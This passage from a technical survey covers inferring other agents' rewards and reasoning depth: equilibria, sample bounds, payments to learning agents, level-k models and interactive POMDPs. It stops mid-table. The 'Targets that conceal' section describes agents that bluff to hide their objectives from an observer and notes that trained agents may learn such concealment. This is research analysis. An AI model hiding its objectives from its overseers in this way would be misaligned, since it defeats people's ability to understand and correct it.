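As with a single agent, mistakes can help with inference. If each player follows the Boltzmann rule and correctly expects the other's mistakes, they are at a quantal response equilibrium. Zero-sum matrix games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, have only one such equilibrium, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains, but other games can have several. With beta equal to 1, the forager game has three: B goes to the berries on about 15%, 60% or 96% of days, while C goes on about 96%, 60% or 15%, respectively. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends assuming a quantal response equilibrium partly on the grounds that there is only one, but its own Stag Hunt also has three when beta is 4.

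But the mistakes still narrow the range of possible payoffs, whichever equilibrium the players reach. Suppose A sees B at the berries on 15% of days and C there on 96%. If A knows that beta is 1, it can infer from B's odds that the berries are worth about 1.7 less to B than the apples, averaged over C's choices. This gives w = 8, whereas if B never made mistakes, A could infer only that w is at most 12.

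That calculation relied on A knowing how the foragers share food. Without that knowledge, A can't work out B's full payoff table from B's policy, because the payoffs depend on every player's actions and the policy covers only B's. In a two-by-two game, B's policy is a single probability, but its payoff table has four entries. With five actions each, the policy has four independent probabilities and the table has 25 entries. A can recover only how B's actions compare on average, given what C usually does.

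Further assumptions can make it possible to recover the rewards. *On Feasible Rewards* proves that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each reward is the sum of two parts, each depending on only one player's action. The forager game meets neither condition, since what B gains by going to the berries depends on whether C is there. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the payoffs of a zero-sum matrix game, assuming the payoffs have a known linear form.

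### How much play the observer has to see

A also has to estimate the players' strategies from a limited number of days, which can be hard. Suppose C is always at the berries. If B never joins C, w can be anything up to 12. If B joins C on one day in a million, B must be indifferent, so w is exactly 12. A would have to watch for millions of days to tell these cases apart. Because B could join C even less often, Barbara and colleagues proved that no fixed amount of data is enough to estimate the payoff set for every exact equilibrium.

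They give two ways around this. The first is to assume that every action a player uses has some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, about 300 observations are enough to see any given action at least once with 95% confidence. After that, the number of observations needed is proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where n is the number of actions, ε is the largest error allowed in any payoff, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The second is to assume that the players are only close to equilibrium, so that neither could gain more than α by switching. The number needed is then proportional to

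(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

when ε is small. Halving the error takes four times as much data in both cases. In the second, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much, so players who come closer to equilibrium can be harder to learn from.

Barbara and colleagues use a simple method that counts how often each player takes each action and returns every payoff table for which those frequencies form an equilibrium. They also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The theorems cover two players who choose independently and never change their strategies.

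### Inferred rewards and new co-players

*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) tested whether inferred rewards still work with different players. Its method avoids solving the whole game by splitting it into single-agent problems, inferring each player's reward while assuming the other players keep to their observed behaviour.

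The method reproduces behaviour fairly well. In a chase game similar to Yu and colleagues' landmark task, no player could gain more than about 0.07 by abandoning the learned behaviour, compared with about 41 for random behaviour. But the rewards it infers can be misleading, as Fu and colleagues showed with Chicken, a game in which two drivers approach a crossing and each can swerve or go straight. A driver gains a little by going straight if the other swerves, and both lose heavily if neither does. When driver 1 always swerved and driver 2 always went straight, the method inferred that driver 1 likes swerving and driver 2 likes going straight, whatever the other does. The inferred rewards left out the heavy loss from a crash. They predict that driver 1 would swerve even against a driver who always swerves, when it would do better to go straight.

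Fu and colleagues then simulated first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Four bidders valued the item at 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0 on average. After inferring the first bidder's reward, they lowered the average valuations of the other three by 1 and measured how much the first bidder would earn by pursuing the inferred reward:

| First bidder's strategy | Payoff against the original rivals | Payoff against the new rivals |
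|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play with its true valuation | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copying its behaviour in the original auction | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Pursuing a reward inferred with a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Pursuing a reward with one unknown, its valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network's reward did no better with the new rivals than copying the old behaviour. The simpler reward did almost as well as the true one, but it had the large advantage of already containing the rules of the auction, so the method had to find only one number. The experiment shows that a reward can carry over to new players when the observer knows its form, but not how to find that form.

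Fu and colleagues propose a test for rewards that should carry over. Whatever the other players do, the most a player could earn under the inferred reward should be close to the most it could earn under the true one. This test is too weak by itself. For example, if B prefers berries, its two trips are worth 3 and 5 when it is alone. An observer that swapped these values would get B's best payoff right but its choice wrong, so an experimenter should also check that the same action is best under both rewards.

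### Choosing what the target responds to

Fu and colleagues suggest that the natural remedy is to watch the same agent play against different opponents. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study an observer that can arrange this because it is one of the players. It acts as a leader, committing to how often it will take each action, and a follower responds. The leader needs to know only enough about the follower's reward to choose its own policy well. Bergerault and colleagues call this strategic identifiability.

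They proved that watching the follower respond to one fixed policy may not be enough to infer its objective, however long the leader watches. Suppose the leader has always split evenly between two actions, and there are two possible followers. The first leans towards response 1 when the leader favours action 1, and towards response 2 when it favours action 2. The second does the reverse. Facing an even split, both are indifferent and behave identically, giving each response half the time. If the leader earns 1 for every response 1, it should always take action 1 with the first follower and action 2 with the second. With beta equal to 1, the right choice gets response 1 with probability 0.62 and the wrong one with probability 0.38. For any fixed policy, some pair of followers causes this problem.

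A leader that varies its policy can tell the two apart. Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm estimates the follower's reward after each response, then chooses the policy whose next response should be most informative. After K rounds, the leader's loss from acting on the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. They proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. In a simulated wildlife park, where rangers had to infer what poachers wanted, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative tested, including ones that learned from an equilibrium they were given.

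The guarantee requires a single-step game, a reward that is linear in known features, and a follower that makes Boltzmann errors with a known beta. It also requires a warm-up period that grows exponentially with beta and the size of the reward weights. Increasing their product from 1 to 5 makes the warm-up about 15,000 times as long, although the algorithm can run with a shorter one in practice. A follower that knew the leader was studying it might respond differently, which the theorem doesn't account for.

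### Paying targets that are still learning

The methods so far assume that the target has settled into a strategy or responds at once to a new one. Suppose B prefers berries but doesn't know about C at first. It goes to the apples on about 12% of early trips. Once it has learned that C wins half the races, it goes there on about 88%. If A watches equal numbers of early and late trips, it sees B at the apples about half the time. A would then infer that the berries are worth 12 if it assumed B had always known about C, or 6 if it assumed B never found out. A needs to model how B's expectations change, or use a method that doesn't require knowing them.

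Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, developed a method for inferring the objectives of agents that respond to one another. They assume that each agent has no regret in the long run, meaning that any shortfall between its average payoff and what it would have earned by always taking the best single action shrinks toward zero. Many learning algorithms have this property, and the observer doesn't need to know which one an agent uses. The observer can pay agents for particular actions, and these payments are added to their ordinary payoffs.

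Zhang and colleagues start with equal payments and, after each round, reduce the payment for whatever the agent has just done and raise the others to keep the total constant. If B's trips to the apples and the berries are worth 0.3 and 0.5, the average payments approach 1.1 for apples and 0.9 for berries. Each trip is then worth 1.4 including its payment, and the difference between the payments is how much more B values the berries. Raising the payment for apples until B switches could give the wrong difference, because a learning agent responds to past payments as well as current ones and may switch late.

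With several agents, the observer sends each one a private signal. The signals tell all but one agent which action to take, and the observer pays those agents well for obeying while it studies how the remaining agent responds. It repeats this for every agent and every combination of the other agents' actions. The observer can then learn what the agents would do in situations they might never reach on their own, which it couldn't learn from equilibrium data.

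Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of rounds grows as a power of the number of action combinations, and as 1/ε², where ε is the required precision. Ten times the precision therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds. They also proved that neither kind of growth can be avoided entirely. It is an open question whether payments would be enough without the signals.

The method can't recover the part of an agent's payoff that depends only on what others do. Suppose B envies C, so B's payoff falls by 2 whenever C goes to the berries. The loss is the same wherever B goes, so it never affects B's choice, and no payment for B's own actions would reveal it. This matters for experiments on social preferences, where B's feelings about C may be what A wants to know. The method also needs a form of payment that the target values. In a simulation, the experimenter can add to the target's reward,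 but a language model that has a goal only in its prompt may not treat a payment as added reward.

### Why other agents' payoffs matter

No-regret agents can learn without knowing anyone else's payoffs, but Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell gave one reason to infer them in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003). They call a rule for adjusting strategies uncoupled if each player's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone does, but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single Nash equilibrium.

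The forager game gives some intuition for this. In the equilibrium where both players mix, C goes to the berries on two thirds of days because that makes B indifferent. If the berries were worth 10 to B instead of 8, C would have to go on six sevenths of days, even though C's own payoffs hadn't changed. C's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on B's payoff, which an uncoupled rule doesn't let C use directly.

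The theorem applies to players who adjust smoothly and without randomness, in response only to the current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that uncoupled players can reach a Nash equilibrium if they experiment at random and remember recent play. Some simple uncoupled rules also lead average play to a correlated equilibrium, a looser kind in which players can coordinate through a shared signal, as B and C do when they take turns. So agents can sometimes reach an equilibrium without knowing what the others want. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that agents who do know will reach one, or that reaching one will earn them more.

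### Inferring utilities in an evolving population

Experimenters can partly test whether knowing other agents' utilities helps an agent by letting agents that infer utilities compete with agents that don't. Max Kleiman-Weiner, Alejandro Vientós, David Rand and Joshua Tenenbaum did this in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025). Their Bayesian Reciprocator uses Bayes' rule to infer other agents' preferences, beliefs and strategies from their actions. It values another agent's payoff as well as its own, but only to the extent that it believes the other agent cooperates in the same way.

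To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose B can give C some berries, which lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises C's by 5. If B weights C's payoff by the probability that C is also a reciprocator, B will share when that probability is above 2/5. Each selfish act by C lowers the probability, and B stops sharing once it falls below 2/5.

Its competitors included standard strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, and win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Both work only if "cooperate" is the same move every time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also used a generator that produces a new game for every interaction, so there may be no earlier move to copy. An agent that has inferred how much another agent cares about its payoff can still use that estimate in a game neither has seen before.

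The Bayesian Reciprocator sustained cooperation when the same agents met repeatedly and when they met only once but others could watch. In the evolutionary competition, where strategies with higher payoffs become more common, it outcompeted the simpler strategies and sustained cooperation across a wider range of games and error rates. This is good evidence that inferring utilities can raise an agent's payoff, at least if the agent also reciprocates. Because the Bayesian Reciprocator combines inference with a particular way of valuing others, its success doesn't show how much either contributes alone. Selection acts on payoffs, so an agent with inaccurate beliefs could spread as long as those beliefs led it to cooperate with the right partners.

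## Estimating how far another agent reasons

Methods that assume an equilibrium assume that every player predicts the others correctly, but real players often don't. B may go to the apples because it expects C at the berries, or to the berries because it expects C to have thought of that and stayed away. To infer B's objective from such a choice, A also has to estimate B's reasoning depth, the number of steps of "I think that you think" B carries out.

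### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game in which each extra step of reasoning leads to a different choice. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives another 20.

Someone who gives no thought to the other player will ask for 20. Someone who expects the other player to do that should ask for 19, which would earn 39 shekels. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In a level-k model, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as asking for 20, and a level-k player makes the best response to a player at level k − 1. The choice at level k is therefore 20 − k. These choices can be best even when players are uncertain about each other. For example, asking for 18 is best for anyone who believes that more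 than 52.5% of players will ask for 19, even if all the others ask for 20.

No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always gain by switching. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players choose randomly from 15 to 20, with probabilities that make each of these requests earn 20 on average. For example, asking for 19 earns 20 on average if the other player asks for 20 5% of the time, since 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20.

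Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students who had not studied game theory. The last column of the table shows what each request would earn on average against these students, calculated from their choices.

| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Students | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
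| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

About three quarters of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to levels 3, 2 and 1. Other students from the same university played two variants. In one, a request of 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the other, every request below 20 costs the same 3 shekels, so asking for less than 19 costs nothing extra. The most common choice in both was 19, made by 47% and 40% of players. Both variants draw more attention to 20, and Arad and Rubinstein suggest that players therefore expected others to choose it. Similar students can thus appear to reason less deeply after a small change to the rules.

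Level-k players expect everyone else to be exactly one level below them. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, whose frequencies follow a Poisson distribution. The best fit to the students' choices has an average level of 2.36. At that value, a level-4 player expects to meet more level-2 players than level-3 players, and so asks for 17, as a level-3 player does. An observer using this model therefore cannot distinguish level 3 from level 4 by a single request.

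### Why one choice is weak evidence of depth

A level-k model assigns a level to every possible request, however the player arrived at it. When Arad and Rubinstein asked the students to explain their choices, nearly all who had asked for 18 or 19 described step-by-step reasoning, as did 77% of those who had asked for 17. But many who had asked for 16 or less said they had guessed, and only one student described 16 as a fourth step. An observer who saw only the requests would place a student who guessed 14 at level 6. The best-fitting mixture of levels treated 32% of the choices as random.

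Even a player who requests 17 may not have reasoned three steps. That request earned the most against these students, so somebody who had seen their results could choose it without thinking about anyone's beliefs. This is a particular problem for testing language models, which may have read about the game during training.

Players can also appear to reason more deeply when they have less time to think. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter (2013) found that play moved closer to the equilibrium when players had to hurry. Half of all equilibrium requests are 15 or 16, so this shift would count as deeper reasoning in a level-k model. Lindner and Sutter suggest that players under time pressure relied more on intuition and felt less drawn to the higher numbers, though they acknowledge that the match with equilibrium may be a coincidence.

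A low level may also reflect what a player believes about others. Someone who can reason ten steps ahead should still ask for 19 if they expect the other player to ask for 20. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) gives a formal account of how people infer beliefs, and it separates how deeply an agent can reason from how deeply it thinks a particular target reasons.

Reasoning depth is also different from planning horizon, which is how many moves ahead an agent looks. Rampal (2022) compared models of how people play the race game, in which players can see every earlier move. A model in which players have limited foresight and are unsure how far ahead their opponent can see explained the data better than a level-k model adapted to such games. In the forager example, the two limits can produce the same behaviour, since B may go to the apples because it is short-sighted or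 because it has reasoned that C will be at the berries. If B prefers berries, the experimenter can distinguish these explanations by removing C. A short-sighted B will still go to the apples, but a B that was avoiding C will usually switch to the berries.

Experimenters who study people get better evidence by looking for a consistent pattern across many games, or by recording which information a player looks up before choosing. An experimenter who programs the target agent can set its reasoning level and check the observer's estimate against it.

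### How the assumed level changes the inferred objective

An error about B's level can become an error about its preference. Take the game from the previous section, in which B and C choose a bush at the same time and share the food if they choose the same one. C prefers berries and assumes that B does too. A level-0 B ignores C. A level-1 B expects C at the berries, and a level-2 B expects C to have gone to the apples to avoid it. To keep the arithmetic simple, B is certain about where C will be, and follows the Boltzmann rule with beta equal to 1. A starts with an even chance that B has no preference, and updates after one trip:

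| B's level, according to A | "No preference" after a trip to the apples | "No preference" after a trip to the berries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Equal chance of each | 0.70 | 0.24 |

If B is at level 1, its trip to the apples is almost no evidence that it prefers them, because B would probably avoid C whatever it preferred. If B is at level 2, the same trip is strong evidence, because a B that preferred berries would have expected to have them to itself.

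The effect doesn't grow steadily with depth. A level-1 B that prefers berries goes to the apples on 88% of trips, compared with 12% at level 0 and 2% at level 2. An observer who is wrong by one level can therefore be further from the truth than one who is wrong by two.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In the forager game, B is certain what C will do, but in most environments an agent has to work out what another agent believes and revise its view as it sees more. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi give a general method for this in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011). Their method extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent gives each possible state a probability, updates these probabilities after each observation, and uses them to plan.

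The interactive POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the state. Agent i assigns a probability to each pair (s, m), where s is the physical state and m is a model of agent j. The model includes what j believes, what it can do and observe, and its reward function. Value learning is then part of the ordinary belief update, because i's probability that j has a given reward function is the total probability of the models that contain it.

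Since j's beliefs can include beliefs about i, the nesting could go on forever and be impossible to compute, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a finite level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents as random noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 agent it faces, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on. Their level-0 agent still plans carefully, whereas a level-0 player in the 11–20 game asks for 20, so the same level can mean different amounts of thought in different papers.

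After each step, i updates its beliefs as follows:

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) P(aⱼ | m) T(s′ | s, a) Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, a) Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, a)

Here b is i's old belief and b′ its new one, a is the pair of actions, T gives the probability of the next state, and Oᵢ and Oⱼ give the probabilities of what each agent observes. The sum runs over the old states and models, j's possible actions, and the observations that would turn model m into m′. Agent i solves each model's planning problem to predict what j will do. Then i works out how the two actions would change the world, what j would observe, and how j would change its beliefs. Finally, i gives more weight to the possibilities that make its own observation likely, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

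Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the tiger's door costs 100, finding the prize earns 10, and listening costs 1. A growl seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. Neither agent knows where the tiger is at first, and i knows this about j. It can therefore predict that j will listen, and that j will then give the left door a probability of either 0.85 or 0.15. Suppose i also listens, and hears a growl on the left and no creaking door:

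| Where the tiger is | j's probability for the left | i's prediction | After i hears the growl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.13 |

So i now gives the left a probability of 0.85 and thinks there is about a three in four chance that j also favours the left, although it has not seen or heard j do anything.

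In this example, i already knows j's reward function. It becomes a value learning problem if i instead thinks there is an even chance that j doesn't mind the tiger at all. In that case j would open a door at once, since it has a 50% chance of the prize and nothing to lose, whereas an agent that fears the tiger would listen. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version, i hears a creak with probability 0.95 if j opens a door and 0.10 if j listens. A creak would therefore raise i's probability that j doesn't mind the tiger from 0.50 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.90.

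The original framework assumes that j always takes one of its best actions, but later versions often use the Boltzmann rule instead.

The amount of computation grows quickly with each level because every model of j above level 0 contains its own set of models of i. With M models at each level, the number of planning problems an agent at level l has to solve is proportional to M^l. If i considers three possible reward functions and five possible beliefs for j, it has 15 models of j. It then has to solve about 15 problems at level 1, 225 at level 2 and 3,375 at level 3, and each can be hard on its own. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) describes a method that reduces part of this computation by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level, but it doesn't reduce the number of policies an agent has to consider.

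### What further levels are worth

The first level of modelling can help a great deal. In the tiger game, a level-0 agent assumes that the other agent listens 80% of the time and opens each door 10% of the time, whatever has happened so far. After hearing one growl, a level-1 agent with two steps left can predict that the other will listen with probability 0.97. This helps it plan better, but it still earns less than it would alone, because the tiger moves when the other agent opens a door.

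Pitliya et al. give a similar example with apples on a 3-by-3 grid. Two agents start at equal distances from the only apple they know about. Without theory of mind, both go to it and one gets nothing. When one agent models the other, it searches elsewhere and finds a second apple, so both eat. The other agent has no model of its partner, so this task requires only one level of theory of mind.

Levels of theory of mind beyond the second seem to add less. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) gives its agents second-order theory of mind, meaning that they model what other players believe about their beliefs. It doesn't go deeper because earlier work found that agents with first- and second-order theory of mind beat shallower opponents, while deeper levels brought limited benefit.

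In the 11–20 game, reasoning too many steps ahead lowers a player's earnings. Against the students in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, average earnings rise from 20.4 at level 2 to 23.0 at level 3, then fall to 22.4 at level 4 and 16.2 at level 5. An extra step raises earnings only if enough of the other players are one step behind, so a player who reasons deeply still needs a good estimate of how deeply the others reason.

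### Estimating effort and objective together

Reasoning about others is only one of the computations an agent may cut short. An agent searching for a route, for example, may stop early. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate effort and objective together. They treat the amount of computation behind each action as an unknown number n and average over its possible values:

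P(a | s) = Σ P(n) P(a | s, R, n)

Here R is the reward function, and P(n) is the probability that the agent spends n steps of computation. The method searches for the R and P(n) that make the observed actions most likely. Rerunning the agent's reasoning for every n would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues model agents with algorithms that improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A single run of 20 steps then also gives the answers for 1 to 19 steps.

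Boltzmann choice cannot represent a limit on how far an agent searches. Suppose an agent picks an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue star when the orange one is harder to find. If the path lengths are the same in both cases, so are the values, and the Boltzmann rule predicts the same choice. An agent with a limited search might go to the blue star in the second case because it never finds the path to the orange one.

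Jacob and colleagues tested this in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount to the agent. They simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, then tried to infer each agent's search depth and the value of each exit. The inferred depths were almost perfectly accurate. The method predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new situations, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. The Boltzmann model's estimates did not differ significantly between the five agents.

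The results are less encouraging for inferring the agents' rewards. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, because the inferred depths were almost right. Some errors were probably unavoidable, since the agents chose partly at random. But the observer also knew exactly how the agents searched, which gave it an advantage.

Their other two tests used human data. In one, covering 46,994 rounds, a speaker describes one of three colour patches so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a better purple. The model inferred that the weakest pairs of players used words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes took the listener's interpretation into account. This difference in depth is plausible, but modelling it barely improved the predictions. The model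 identified the speaker's colour in 84.0% of rounds, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model and 83.3% for a model with no such reasoning.

In the other test, the model estimated how much chess players search before moving. The estimates rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, slightly more than the best earlier approach, which predicted 43.6% to 43.8%. In both human tests the players' objective was known, to communicate in one and to win in the other. Only the maze tested whether an observer can infer effort and an unknown objective at once.

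How long a target takes to act can provide separate evidence of effort. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B is short-sighted, and knows that B pauses before 80% of its trips if it weighs both foods but before only 10% if it is short-sighted. If B goes to the apples and A ignores the timing, A's probability of "no preference" rises from 0.50 to 0.63. If A takes into account that B paused first, it rises to 0.80. If B instead set off at once, it rises to only 0.54, because B probably never considered the berries.

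A pause can also mean that the options are close in value, which would be evidence about the objective. That wouldn't help A here, since the two trips differ by 2 under both hypotheses. An experimenter using timing should therefore vary the values as well, so that difficulty and effort don't always change together. The pauses also have to come from the target's own computation, because a fixed delay programmed before each move provides no information.

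### Targets that teach

So far the target has acted without regard to the observer. If it knows that someone is drawing conclusions from its behaviour, it may choose its actions to influence those conclusions. Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, gives the example of a driver who flashes their headlights to tell another driver to check theirs. The signal works only if the second driver asks why someone would flash their lights, which the first driver expects them to do. An observer who didn't recognise the flash as a message might wrongly conclude that the first driver enjoys flashing their lights.

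A target has a reason to teach an observer that will use what it learns to help the target. This is the idea behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine both earn the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person may do better by demonstrating what they want than by acting as they would alone.

The forager example shows how a demonstration can mislead an observer who doesn't recognise it as one. Suppose apples are worth 4 to B and berries 5. The berries aren't worth the longer walk, so B goes to the apples on 73% of trips when nobody is watching. Now suppose that after each trip A brings B ten more portions of whichever food B chose. A trip to the berries is then worth 5 − 3 + 50 = 52 and a trip to the apples 4 − 1 + 40 = 43, so B almost always walks to the berries. If A ignores its own deliveries, it can explain these walks only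 by giving berries a high value, and with enough trips it will estimate that they are worth 15. If A includes the deliveries in B's planning problem, it will correctly estimate 5.

Both observers correctly infer that B prefers berries to apples. The first misjudges how strong the preference is, which would matter if A later had to decide whether to walk a long way for berries.

Steiner hopes that value learning, like communication, could need only a few layers of modelling, with crude models at the bottom and better ones built on them. He also points out that people are inconsistent, which makes it hard to infer their preferences from their behaviour at any layer.

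### Targets that conceal

If the observer will use what it learns against the target, the target has a reason to hide its objective. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with a buyer and a seller. The seller watches the buyer walk to either an apple or an orange and eat it. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer chooses which to buy. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, and so do their distances and their prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values.

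The simplest buyer treats its two choices as unrelated. The simplest seller assumes it faces such a buyer and infers the buyer's values by ordinary inverse planning. If the buyer walks 8 steps to the apple, the seller concludes the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8.

A more sophisticated buyer predicts this and plans around it. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth 0 to the buyer, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 10. A simple buyer would normally take the orange, gaining 10 − 9 = 1. The sophisticated buyer takes the apple, losing 1, so that it can buy the orange for less later. The simple seller believes that a buyer takes the apple only if it is worth more than the walk. If the seller ignores the possibility of mistakes, it now considers every value from 1 to 10 equally likely for the apple. Its average estimates are 5.5 for the apple and 4.5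 for the orange, when the true values are 0 and 10. The seller's calculation would be correct for a simple buyer, but this buyer reasons one level deeper than the seller assumes. Knowing exactly how often the buyer makes mistakes would not reduce the error.

A seller that expects this trick learns nothing when the buyer takes an apple 1 step away, because the sophisticated buyer would do that whatever it preferred, so the choice doesn't affect the seller's prices. But if the buyer walks a long way to the apple, this seller treats the choice as strong evidence, since bluffing that way would take many steps. A buyer that reasons one level deeper can deceive this seller only slightly, and only in a few layouts, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. Otherwise it behaves much like the buyer one level below it.

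Alon and colleagues measured how much information the buyer's first choice carries about its preferences, using the same kind of measure that gave 0.47 bits for B's original choice. Both deceptive buyers' choices generally revealed less than the simple buyer's. The sceptical seller could protect itself from the bluff, but it could not recover information that the choice no longer carried. An experimenter who wants to infer the buyer's preferences would do better to move the fruit so that the buyer loses more by bluffing than it gains.

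These buyers were programmed only to maximise their own reward, and they deceived the seller because its gain was their loss. An experimenter can therefore create a concealing target by giving it a model of the observer and interests that conflict with the observer's. Even a simple target may become a concealing one during training if it repeatedly meets an observer that exploits what it infers about the target.

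### Observers that assume too much depth

An observer can also be too suspicious. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and a receiver accepts or rejects the split. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. Some senders make random offers. Others follow a simple rule, starting very low, raising the offer after a rejection and lowering it after an acceptance. A receiver that recognises this rule can reject offers until they improve.

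A strategic sender exploits the receiver by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple sender would not make. The receiver takes it to be random, concludes that rejecting offers will have no effect, and accepts the low offers that follow. A receiver that reasons more deeply knows about the pretence, and gets a better share by pretending to be harder to please than it is.

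The deeper receiver does badly against the simple sender, however. It assumes that any sender that isn't random must be strategic, and a strategic sender would not open with an offer close to zero, so it concludes that the sender is random and accepts most offers. Because the receiver rarely rejects anything, the sender has no reason to offer more, and the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake. A shallower receiver would have earned more. When the sender really is random, the deeper receiver takes about 5 rounds to recognise this, compared with 2 for the shallower one.

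In these simulations, this happens because the deeper receiver never considers that its sender might be simple, even though it uses a model of the simple sender to predict what others believe. An observer can avoid this by giving some probability to every level it can model. In the forager table, an A that considers levels 0, 1 and 2 equally likely assigns a probability of 0.70 to "no preference" after one trip to the apples. An A that is sure of a single level assigns between 0.53 and 0.97, depending on the level.

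Considering more levels also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour, so how it measures confidence matters. In one version of Gurney and Marsella's account, each candidate explanation gets a score f between 0 and 1 for how well it fits, and confidence is 1 minus the product of the (1 − f) terms. Two explanations that each score 0.9 give a confidence of 0.99, even if B prefers berries in one and not in the other. Gurney and Marsella state that this number measures whether the behaviour makes sense, not whether the best explanation is right. For value learning, A should instead add up the probabilities of all explanations that share an objective, whatever level of reasoning they assume, and compare the totals.

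## Deciding when to model another agent

Inferring B's objective costs A some thought, and working out how far B reasons costs more. If A has to solve hundreds of planning problems to choose between two bushes, it may do better to pick one and go. The usual guide is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the cost of the thinking. If an agent would act straight after a computation c, the value is

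VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

Here b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what it will believe after the computation, and U(a | b) is the payoff it expects from action a given b. E averages over the possible results of the computation, because the agent doesn't know the result in advance.

Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the idea in 1968, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Good wanted to use it to control search in chess. Russell and Wefald developed the theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), where the agent may also continue thinking after c. Later accounts of their definition differ on which cost to subtract. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) subtracts the cost of the whole series of computations, while *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering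 Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) subtracts only the cost of c. Subtracting the whole cost is safer, because otherwise the cost of any later thinking is left out.

### When A should infer B's preference

Suppose A earns 1 if it goes to the bush B doesn't pick, and nothing if it goes to the same bush as B. Before choosing, A can infer B's preference from a record of one earlier trip B made in the same layout. The table compares the original layout with one in which the berries are 7 steps away, so a trip to them is worth −3 to B if B has no preference and 1 if B prefers berries.

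| | Berries 3 steps away | Berries 7 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| B goes to the apples, if no preference | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| B goes to the apples, if it prefers berries | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| A is right without inference | 0.50 | 0.94 |
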